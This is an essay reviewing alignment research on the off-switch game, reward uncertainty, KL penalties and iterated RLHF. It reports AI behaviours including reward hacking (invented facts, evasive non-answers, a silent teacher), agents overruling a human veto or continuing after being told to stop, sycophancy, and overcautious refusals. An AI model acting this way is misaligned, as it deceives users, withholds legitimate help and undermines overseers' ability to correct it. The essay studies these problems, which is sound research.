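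A robot can also be too uncertain. If it knows nothing about what people want, it can't tell which action to propose, and this matters more when it has more options. In simulations by the same team, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Some people are also poor judges. For example, the team says a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch.

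All of this assumes that the robot's payoff is the same as the human's. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to make agents accept correction whatever their goal, criticizes the off-switch result for this assumption, because building an agent that tries to maximize a person's utility is itself an open problem. A machine that maximizes paperclips may be unsure how many a plan will produce, but that gives it no reason to care whether people approve of the plan, unless they know more than it does about making paperclips.

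### Listening and obeying

The argument for waiting closely resembles a theorem about the value of information, which I. J. Good published in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces the idea back to two manuscript pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Suppose someone can run a free experiment before choosing among several acts. Let $g(k,j)$ be the contribution to the expected value of act $j$ from the cases where the experiment gives result $k$. A person who chooses now needs one act for every result, whereas a person who runs the experiment can pick the best act for each result. The theorem is that

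$$\sum_k \max_j\, g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the result, because information that could not change the decision has no value to the person deciding.

The experiment also must not change which acts are available. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is dry.

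Waiting in the off-switch game differs from running an experiment because the robot lets the human make the final decision. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how much this matters using an example from *Human Compatible*. Rob, a digital assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In Russell's version, the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. Neth changes the range to −10 to 90. Booking is now worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice never errs. If her answer is wrong with probability $e$, asking is worth $40.5 - 41e$, so an error rate above about 1.2% would make Rob book without asking.

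Rob would still be happy to hear Alice's opinion, since listening has no downside. But at an error rate of 2%, he would book the hotel even if she said no, because he would assume her answer was a mistake. Likewise, above the threshold of 0.39 in the earlier example, the action's expected value stays positive even after a veto, so an agent that made the final decision itself would listen to the human and then overrule them.

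Whether an agent should obey therefore depends on how confident it is in its own decision and in the human's, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017). If Rob's beliefs are sound, Alice loses nothing on average when he skips the question. If he is overconfident, he will skip questions he needed to ask. Neth argues that this undermines the purpose of the off-switch game, which was to make machines safe without anyone having to specify preferences exactly. Designers now have to worry about the machine's initial beliefs instead. That is a fair criticism of any guarantee that the machine will always defer, but the uncertain robot still has an advantage over one that acts on a point estimate. It defers to anyone who is wrong less than 39% of the time, while the certain robot defers only to someone who is never wrong.

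An agent may also know things that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that writes code to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The code works on one version or the other, and only the assistant knows which. Each combination is equally likely:

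| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve when the computer runs version 2.0 and refuse when it runs version 1.0, which earns 1 point on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0, where a mistake would crash the computer. So even a perfectly rational user can be better off with an assistant that doesn't always defer. In other examples, the best assistant defers less when the user is given more information.

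In the original game, the human is also the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source, it might disable its switch, learn about $U$ from that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of other sources as a separate condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

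### Why error bars don't make an agent ask

A reward model's score doesn't show how reliable it is. An agent can estimate the uncertainty and lower the scores of doubtful responses, but it can then miss gains that deferring to a human would keep. In the off-switch example, the action has an estimated value of 2.5 points and a standard deviation of about 11.5. Subtracting half the standard deviation lowers the estimate to about −3.2, so a pessimistic agent refuses to act and gets 0. It avoids a 30% chance of losing 15 points but gives up a 70% chance of gaining 10. An agent that defers to a reliable human gets 7 on average.

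Developers who train several reward models to gauge the uncertainty might use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus some multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The expectation is over the possible rewards for response $y$ to prompt $x$. A very large $\beta$ gives the average reward, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the worst case. With $\beta$ at 100, the action in the example scores about 1.8, and the agent goes ahead. With $\beta$ at 10, it scores −4.7, and the agent refuses. No value of $\beta$ makes the agent ask, because the formula has no term for what a person might answer. Once developers have chosen $\beta$, $\tilde r$ is a fixed function of the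 prompt and the response, like the original score.

A language model can respond by asking the user a question. Lowering the scores of uncertain answers makes a question look better by comparison, but it does the same for a refusal or a platitude. To favor the question, training has to give it credit for the 7 points that become available once the user has answered. A reward model that scores one response at a time gives this credit only if labelers anticipated the benefit and rated good questions accordingly.

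Pessimism can still be valuable when there is nobody to ask. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and got widely varying scores for one correct answer. They then simulated a choice among three options in which the worst option had the least reliable score. Starting from a policy that picked at random, ordinary optimization had a 39% chance of producing a worse one. Penalizing changes more heavily where scores were less reliable reduced that chance to 0.15%. This penalty keeps the policy near its starting point where scores are unreliable, which is sensible if the starting point is safe, but doesn't reveal which option is best.

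Neth notes that under some theories of risk-averse choice, an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can rationally turn down free evidence because the evidence might mislead it.

A reward model's uncertainty estimates do lead to asking for help if developers give the system something to consult. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast reward model for most comparisons during training and send the uncertain ones to a slower language model that reasons before deciding. On a hard set of comparisons, one of the best conventional reward models was right 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while the reasoning judge DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time. Sending the uncertain comparisons to the judge improved results more than sending the same number chosen at random.

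The team measured uncertainty about comparisons because uncertainty about single scores is hard to interpret. A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so two models can disagree widely about each response's score and still agree about which response people will prefer. Some of the spread in the Superman scores could be harmless for this reason.

Xu and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty due to a lack of training data, which a better judge can reduce, from uncertainty due to variation in human preferences, which they call irreducible. The second kind is irreducible for a judge that must give one answer for everyone. But if the 30% in the off-switch example is the share of users who would hate the action, an agent can find out whether a particular user would hate it by asking them, which no judge consulted during training can do.

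### Treating a reward as evidence

Error bars on a reward estimate are useful only if they are wide where the estimate is likely to be wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to identify where that is. Its robot treats the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

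"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer, Alice, who is programming a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She gives it 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and tests it on maps that contain nothing else. Later the robot encounters lava, which Alice forgot about. A robot that takes her reward literally gives lava some arbitrary value and may drive into it.

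Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behavior in the training environment. If $\tilde r$ is the reward Alice wrote and $r^*$ is the one she really has in mind, then

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\left(\kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r)}\left[r^*(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is the path the robot takes on the training maps when it follows $\tilde r$, and $\kappa$ is how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer $r^*$ from $\tilde r$. Because the training maps had no lava, Alice's reward would have served her equally well whether she valued lava at −10, 0 or 10. The robot therefore learns a lot about how Alice values grass but nothing about how she values lava.

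An agent that is uncertain about the reward still has to decide how to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that maximizing the average reward would ignore the uncertainty, so their robot chooses the path that does best under the worst plausible reward. On test maps that were 5% lava, it drove into lava less often than a robot that took its stated reward literally. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted all terrain into dirt, grass and target, since the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target. The researchers concede that such a cautious robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to doing better.

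The same reasoning applies to a reward model, since reward functions that fit the labelers' choices equally well can give different ratings to responses unlike those the labelers compared. Training several networks recovers some of these functions, but Hahami and colleagues caution that the networks can all have the same faults.

Inferring a range of possible rewards is much harder than acting on a single estimate. Inverse reward design has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, and its Lavaland experiments used small grids and simple rewards. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He said the inference methods of the time could not track uncertainty about objectives well enough for truly advanced systems.

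*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added follow-up questions to inverse reward design. In its example, Alice is setting up an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right flight from a practice list, but she never mentions overnight flights because the list didn't reveal the omission. With ordinary inverse reward design, the assistant can tell that it doesn't know her view of overnight flights, but not what that view is. With the active version, it offers her two candidate reward functions, one that would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the assistant learns that she would rather pay $2 more than fly overnight.

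The method chooses the question expected to reveal the most about the true reward. In tests with simulated designers, it made better choices in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design did, and often recovered the true reward completely. But only the designer answers questions, and only before the assistant starts work, so a customer who sleeps well on planes would still get Alice's daytime flights.

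## Does a penalty for drifting from the starting model make up for a wrong reward?

RLHF's standard protection against a faulty reward model is the KL penalty, which is much cruder than a range of possible rewards. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text people have already judged, on the assumption that scores are most reliable for such text.

Defenders of RLHF can argue that an optimizer penalized for drifting from its starting model is not the single-minded maximizer Russell described. Whether they are right depends partly on how much harm the penalty prevents and partly on whether staying close to the starting model's behavior amounts to deferring to humans.

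### Optimizing against a frozen reward model

Measuring overoptimization directly would take a great many human judgments at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of the humans. This "gold" reward model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy, with no KL penalty in most runs, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

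The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The curve that best fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning was

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each setup. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. A policy that drifts about 2.7 times as far as the best stopping point is therefore no better than the model it started from. The team also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which changes no weights and simply keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. There the fitted curve was $d(a - bd)$, which returns to zero at twice the best distance. They chose that formula using runs with $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

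Larger proxies and more comparisons made the decline gentler. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. A larger policy started better and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Normally distributed errors with the same spread everywhere would not produce a decline, because a higher score would still mean higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues think the decline mostly comes from responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy rewards length, and the policy keeps adding length after it stops helping. Their design leaves out another source of error, which arises when labelers' choices don't match what people want.

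A reward model can also look accurate on test data and still produce a bad policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) relate a reward model's average error to the resulting policy's regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best possible one. They prove that for a given data distribution, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model that accurate to produce a policy with high regret.

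Suppose a reward model is right about every response except one, which the starting model gives one time in 10,000. The reward model overrates that response by 100 points. Its average error on the starting model's responses is 0.01 points, yet a policy that maximizes the score will give the overrated response every time. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalizes departures from a reference policy.

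In recent experiments with the penalty switched on, the gold score stopped improving but hardly dropped. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) against proxies built on Qwen and Llama models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in the gold score.

Behavior changed substantially even though the average stayed flat. The team asked the policies about laws, novels, towns and companies that don't exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% and 95% for the two starting models. Policies trained against the Llama proxy learned to avoid answering, typically by explaining how to look the answer up. One of these, the Llama policy, left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 21% before training, and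 its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. Neither proxy checked facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and the Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. They have some evidence, since the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak under a looser penalty and by at most 0.007 under two tighter ones. But these were single runs, and all the drops were small.

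### The case for the penalty

Without a penalty, the policy that maximizes expected reward always gives the highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would be a poor result even if the reward were perfect, because people don't want a language model that has one response to each prompt. With the penalty, the best policy is the one from which DPO starts, with $Z(x)$ again as the rescaling factor:

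$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

For example, suppose the reference model gives one response with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 1 and 3. With $\beta$ at 1, their weights are $0.9 \times e^1 \approx 2.45$ and $0.1 \times e^3 \approx 2.01$, so the policy gives the higher-scoring response only 45% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the exponents are 4 and 12, and the policy gives that response 99.7% of the time, which is close to what an ordinary maximizer would do.

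Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ plays the part of the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. A small $\beta$ treats the reward model's scores as strong evidence and a large one treats them as weak. The penalized objective can also be rewritten as

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right) + \text{constant}$$

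so training pulls the policy toward this posterior and not toward the highest score. The group concludes that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for thinking about fine-tuning language models. If so, the third premise of the argument against RLHF, that developers train the policy to maximize the reward model's score, is only half right.

This reading makes an imperfect reward model easier to defend. If the reference model already writes mostly sensible text, the reward model doesn't have to score every possible string correctly. It only has to guide how training adjusts the probabilities of responses that were already plausible. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes up the same idea, treating a language model as a predictor of text and penalized RLHF as a way of updating its predictions on some condition.

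When the reward has a maximum, the penalty guarantees a limit on how much more likely any output can become. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, gives the limit for rewards of 0 or 1. At the optimum, no output can be more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the starting model. If a harmful response had a one-in-a-million chance and $\beta$ is 0.1, its chance can rise to at most 2.2%. But halving $\beta$ to 0.05 raises the limit on the increase from about 22,000-fold to 485 million-fold, which is too high to offer any protection in this case.

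There is also a principled way to decide how long the leash should be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their simplified mathematical model, $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ can improve the average response by at most an amount proportional to

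$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log M\}}$$

leaving out some constants. The limit applies however cleverly developers use the comparisons. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, a longer leash brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization. Since the relationship is logarithmic, 500 times as many comparisons justify only about 6.2 more nats of divergence, a nat being the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. The formula fitted their experiments very well, although they reweighted or selected samples from a fixed model and didn't train a policy.

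These arguments support limiting how far a policy drifts, but they don't show that the penalty is better than other ways to limit drift. When Gao and colleagues added the penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but not a measurably higher gold score. The effect was much like stopping training early, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings.

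The length of training probably matters in the later experiments too. Wang and colleagues mostly used a $\beta$ of 0.005. At the optimum, each extra point of reward would multiply a response's odds by $e^{200}$, which is practically no restraint. Their policies presumably stayed reasonable partly because training ended after 600 steps.

Developers can also replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this works better than a fixed penalty or one that weakens on a schedule. If each round reaches its optimum, though, the effects multiply. In the example with two responses, four rounds at $\beta = 1$ give the second response the same 99.7% as a single round at $\beta = 0.25$. With repeated replacement, the penalty slows the policy's drift from its original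 behavior but doesn't limit the total drift.

### Large harm from a small departure

The penalty is useful only if bad behavior requires a large KL divergence from the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether it does depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. They call an error heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

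Suppose a policy acts like the reference model nearly all the time, but scores above $t$ in a fraction $10/t$ of its responses. This raises its average reward by about 10 points or more, whatever $t$ is. If the reference model scores above $t$ with probability $P(t)$, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is roughly $(10/t)\ln\left[(10/t)/P(t)\right]$.

| Chance of a score above $t$ under the reference model | KL divergence at $t$ = 1,000 | KL divergence at $t$ = 1,000,000 |
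|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed, $t^{-3}$ | 0.16 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| Light-tailed, $e^{-t}$ | 9.95 nats | 10 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can gain its 10 points with almost no penalty by exploiting rarer and larger errors. If the enormous scores come entirely from error, people are no better off than with the reference model. In the light-tailed case, the penalty for gaining those points stays substantial. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the best policy's true quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens, without limit if quality itself is unbounded.

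They tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of text samples and found the scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of more than 13 nats from the starting model and raised the reward by less than 0.03 points, though a more powerful search might find a worse case.

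Light tails are not enough, because the reward model's errors probably depend on a response's quality. If they didn't, Gao and colleagues' gold scores should have kept rising. Suppose a reward model judges very good and very bad responses accurately but makes large errors about mediocre ones. Its highest scores will then mostly go to mediocre responses that it overrates, and more optimization will select more of them. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

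*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, raises another objection, which concerns the reference model. The paper assumes that people want the policy to stay close to humans they trust. In practice, the policy stays close to a model that imitates those humans, and the model can behave differently from them. Suppose the trusted humans would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a 1% chance. The imitator is still very good, since the humans' divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly gets no penalty, but its divergence from the humans is infinite because it sometimes does what they never would.

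The team's main theorem shows how a capable optimizer could exploit such gaps. It concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the humans behave and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. For any such hypothesis, a slightly longer one says that the humans behave the same way until some unprecedented event, then do whatever maximizes reward. Both hypotheses predict the training data equally well, so training doesn't change their relative weight. If the second is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first. A policy that waits for the event and then maximizes reward therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats.

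More training data helps only by making simple, unprecedented events harder to find, and this provably happens extremely slowly. No real language model is an imitator of this kind, so the theorem shows what careful reasoning under uncertainty permits but doesn't describe how current systems behave.

In a practical test, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with the open model Mixtral as both the student and the reference. After each student reply, the agent received a reward for how positive the reply sounded. They capped the agent's KL divergence from the reference over the whole conversation at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

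With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, and silence left room for many replies. The agent used most of its 20 nats at the start to establish this pattern. Once both sides had gone quiet, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence from it. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

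People disagree about what kind of behavior the penalty restrains. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a LessWrong forum post, suggests that keeping changes in behavior small makes wild solutions less likely. For example, a system trained to carry a grandmother out of a burning building through the front door is unlikely to blow the building up to get her out faster. A commenter replied that the penalty works mostly from sentence to sentence and hardly constrains long-term plans, so a model could write long, beautiful paragraphs that end in blatant reward hacking. The silent teacher is evidence for the commenter's view, because silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the divergence per token was lower.

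The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. Silence was a simple strategy, but its simplicity didn't come from earning the most reward, and the theorem depends on that link. The experiment also resulted in bad teaching rather than a catastrophe.

### Training without a penalty

Many recent models are trained without a KL penalty, so the defense based on it doesn't apply to them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes the penalty as a typical part of RLHF with a learned reward model. But developers have been dropping it in reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and tool use. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10*, which accompanies his textbook, that many recipes for reasoning models no longer include it. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 are trained with neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

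One reason newer methods don't limit the distance from the original model is that a program that checks answers is much harder to overoptimize than a learned reward model. Another is that agents which take dozens of steps have a more pressing problem, because the copy of the model that generates their attempts can come to differ from the copy being trained, which makes training unstable. Newer methods therefore limit the difference between those two copies instead. When Lambert and his co-workers trained an agent to use a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

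Even without the penalty, a policy may stay close to the starting model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of responses that the policy itself produces, so among several solutions with equally high reward, it tends to find one near its starting point. This tendency depends on high reward being available near that point, and nobody sets its strength.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward. It recommends correcting the reward instead. That would give the optimizer a better objective, but the objective would still be fixed before users interact with the policy.

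### When a user objects

The assistance game and the penalized objective both use Bayes' rule, but they update different things. In an assistance game, the robot updates its beliefs about what a person wants, using the person's behavior as evidence. In Korbak and colleagues' reading of the penalized objective, the update changes the probabilities of responses, using the reward model's score as evidence. The second calculation doesn't represent a person who knows something the system doesn't.

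A user's objection still enters only as part of the prompt, as it does with the reward model alone. The penalty also depends on how the reference model responds to that prompt, but the reference model is frozen too, and $\beta$ stays the same whatever the user says.

Defenders of the penalty can reasonably reply that the reference model may already have deferential habits, which the penalty would help protect from a reward model that undervalues them. InstructGPT's reference model, for example, learned from responses that labelers had written to follow instructions, so it had some tendency to do as users asked before reinforcement learning began.

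How much protection this gives depends on $\beta$. Suppose a user tells an agent to stop, and the reference model would stop 99% of the time. The reward model mistakenly scores carrying on 3 points higher than stopping, perhaps because labelers preferred finished work. With $\beta$ at 1, the optimal policy still stops 83% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.25, it stops less than 0.1% of the time. The policy becomes more likely to carry on than stop when the reward model scores carrying on more than $\beta \ln 99$ points higher, which is 4.6 points with $\beta$ at 1 and 1.15 with $\beta$ at 0.25.

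The penalty also preserves whatever else the reference model does. If that model ignores one correction in five, the penalty pulls the policy toward that rate even when the reward model gives higher scores for following corrections. Developers compute the penalty only on training prompts. If few of those contain a user interrupting a task, little prevents training on other prompts from changing how the policy responds to interruptions.

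Habits are least reliable in situations unlike those that produced them, and Russell wants machines to defer because such situations will arise. A reference model trained on thousands of requests for a shorter email will probably shorten an email when asked. It has far fewer relevant examples when an engineer tries to halt an agent during an operation nobody has attempted before. In novel situations like this, Cohen and colleagues expect an imitator to leave the most room for behavior that the humans it imitates would never show.

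Their proposed alternative brings a person back into the decision. It replaces the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible account of the trusted humans would give it. Suppose there are three such accounts of what those humans would do with a damaged backup:

| Action | First account | Second account | Third account | Pessimistic imitator |
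|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore it | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Leave it alone | 35% | 48% | 60% | 35% |
| Delete it | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 75%, and the imitator asks a human for help the other 25% of the time. If one of the plausible accounts is correct, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the humans, and under any finite KL limit it can't take an action that they would never take. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as one from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

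Requests for help become rarer as the imitator learns, but nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator well at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that staying close to human behavior could limit how far a system surpasses it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a similar design, in which the agent believes that rewards could be hugely negative, although the real ones never are. Once it is used to high rewards, it becomes wary of novel schemes, and it can hand control to a safe mentor. In both designs, safety depends on a human being available while the system acts, which the ordinary KL penalty doesn't require.

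## Does collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model restore deference?

The KL penalty leaves a faulty reward model as it is, whereas iterated RLHF tries to correct it by going back to people. Developers repeat the procedure in rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the latest policy.
2. Ask people which response in each pair is better.
3. Retrain the reward model, usually on the old and new judgments together.
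4. Train a policy against the new reward model, and use that policy to begin the next round.

Defenders of RLHF can reply that its objective is fixed only until the next round. If people dislike what the policy does, their next judgments will count against it and change the objective. The strength of this reply depends on which mistakes new judgments can correct, and on whether the policy itself defers to people or only its developers do.

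### What another round can correct

Suppose the first reward model gives higher scores to longer answers, and the policy learns to write 900 words on boiling an egg. In the second round, judges see 900-word answers next to 600-word ones and pick the shorter. The retrained reward model gives padding a lower score, and the next policy writes less of it.

Optimization helps because it exposes the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates a response that the starting model almost never gives, the first batch of comparisons may well miss it. Once a policy has learned to give that response every time, judges can't avoid seeing it.

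Judges also make mistakes, and more rounds don't remove those. Let $u(y)$ be how good response $y$ really is, and $j(y)$ the score that would best match the judges' choices. The reward model's error in round $k$ is then

$$r_k(y) - u(y) = \left[r_k(y) - j(y)\right] + \left[j(y) - u(y)\right]$$

For the kinds of response the latest policy writes, new comparisons reduce the gap between the reward model's score and the value implied by the judges' choices. They don't reduce the gap between that implied value and the response's real value. Suppose the padded recipe scores 5, but its real value is 1 and the judges' choices also imply 1. The next round can remove this 4-point error. But if a confident, wrong answer to a tax question scores 3, the judges' choices also imply 3, and its real value is −2, the new comparisons will support the score of 3 and leave the 5-point error in place.

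Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a likely example. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one. It is less clear how much RLHF adds to the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some kinds of sycophancy can get stronger after RLHF, but that most of the evidence is observational. A common test counts how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees, but that rate also depends on how confident the model was in its original answer.

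Sometimes the problem is the question developers ask the judges. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful responses from Anthropic's models and choose the *more* harmful of two responses at each turn. The data showed what to avoid, but little about how to handle a harmful request well, such as by explaining what is wrong with it. The policy learned to refuse, which was easy and scored highly. More comparisons of the same kind would have done little to change this. The team trained on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and hoped to ask crowdworkers to choose the best response in future.

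Some newer methods retrain the reward model without new human feedback. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model scores the policy's latest responses, sorts them into good and bad, and trains on the result. This may keep it accurate as the policy changes, but it adds no information about what people want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes several methods that reduce or remove the need for fresh human labels. It also cites evidence that rewards a model generates entirely for itself often fail, so developers still need some human preference data.

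### Evidence from repeated rounds

Early RLHF kept updating the reward model with new human comparisons as the agent learned. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, while people compared one- to two-second clips of the agents' behavior throughout training. The team favored pairs of clips for which several reward predictors' predictions differed, though on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

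"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes one set of runs that gathered all the comparisons at the beginning rather than throughout training, using a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The judge made no mistakes, so the agents failed because the comparisons covered only the behavior of an agent that had barely begun to learn.

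Bai and colleagues applied the idea to language models. Their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of very good responses in the data. Roughly every week, they trained new reward models and policies and gave crowdworkers the new policies to use. Because RLHF makes a model's responses less varied, they provided several versions at once.

They also ran a controlled comparison of two policies, each trained on about 44,000 judgments of helpfulness. The first policy's judgments covered only responses from early models. The second's were split equally among responses from early models, responses that an early reward model had selected, and responses from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. But judging got harder as the responses improved. The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices with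 74% accuracy on the early responses and 67% on those from the weekly policies, and its predictions did not match crowdworkers' ratings of the policies.

Meta also collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models, in weekly batches, and trained five versions. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on a new policy's responses, so the developers gathered comparisons on the latest version before each update. They checked their scores against a more general reward model and saw no sign of drift from people's preferences. They suspected the repeated updates had helped.

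Some corrections made between rounds depended on developers noticing a problem and working out a fix, rather than on the new comparisons. Version 3 got worse at writing rhymes after training only on version 2's responses, so later versions also trained on the best responses from earlier ones. Early versions failed to defer to users because they forgot standing instructions. A user could ask for brief answers and get long ones again a few turns later. The developers devised a separate training method for this, after which the model followed such instructions for more than 20 turns.

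Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the effect of repeatedly collecting feedback and retraining the reward model. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model, which had 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each of the four rounds used comparisons on 1,000 instructions and 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They ran most setups eight times.

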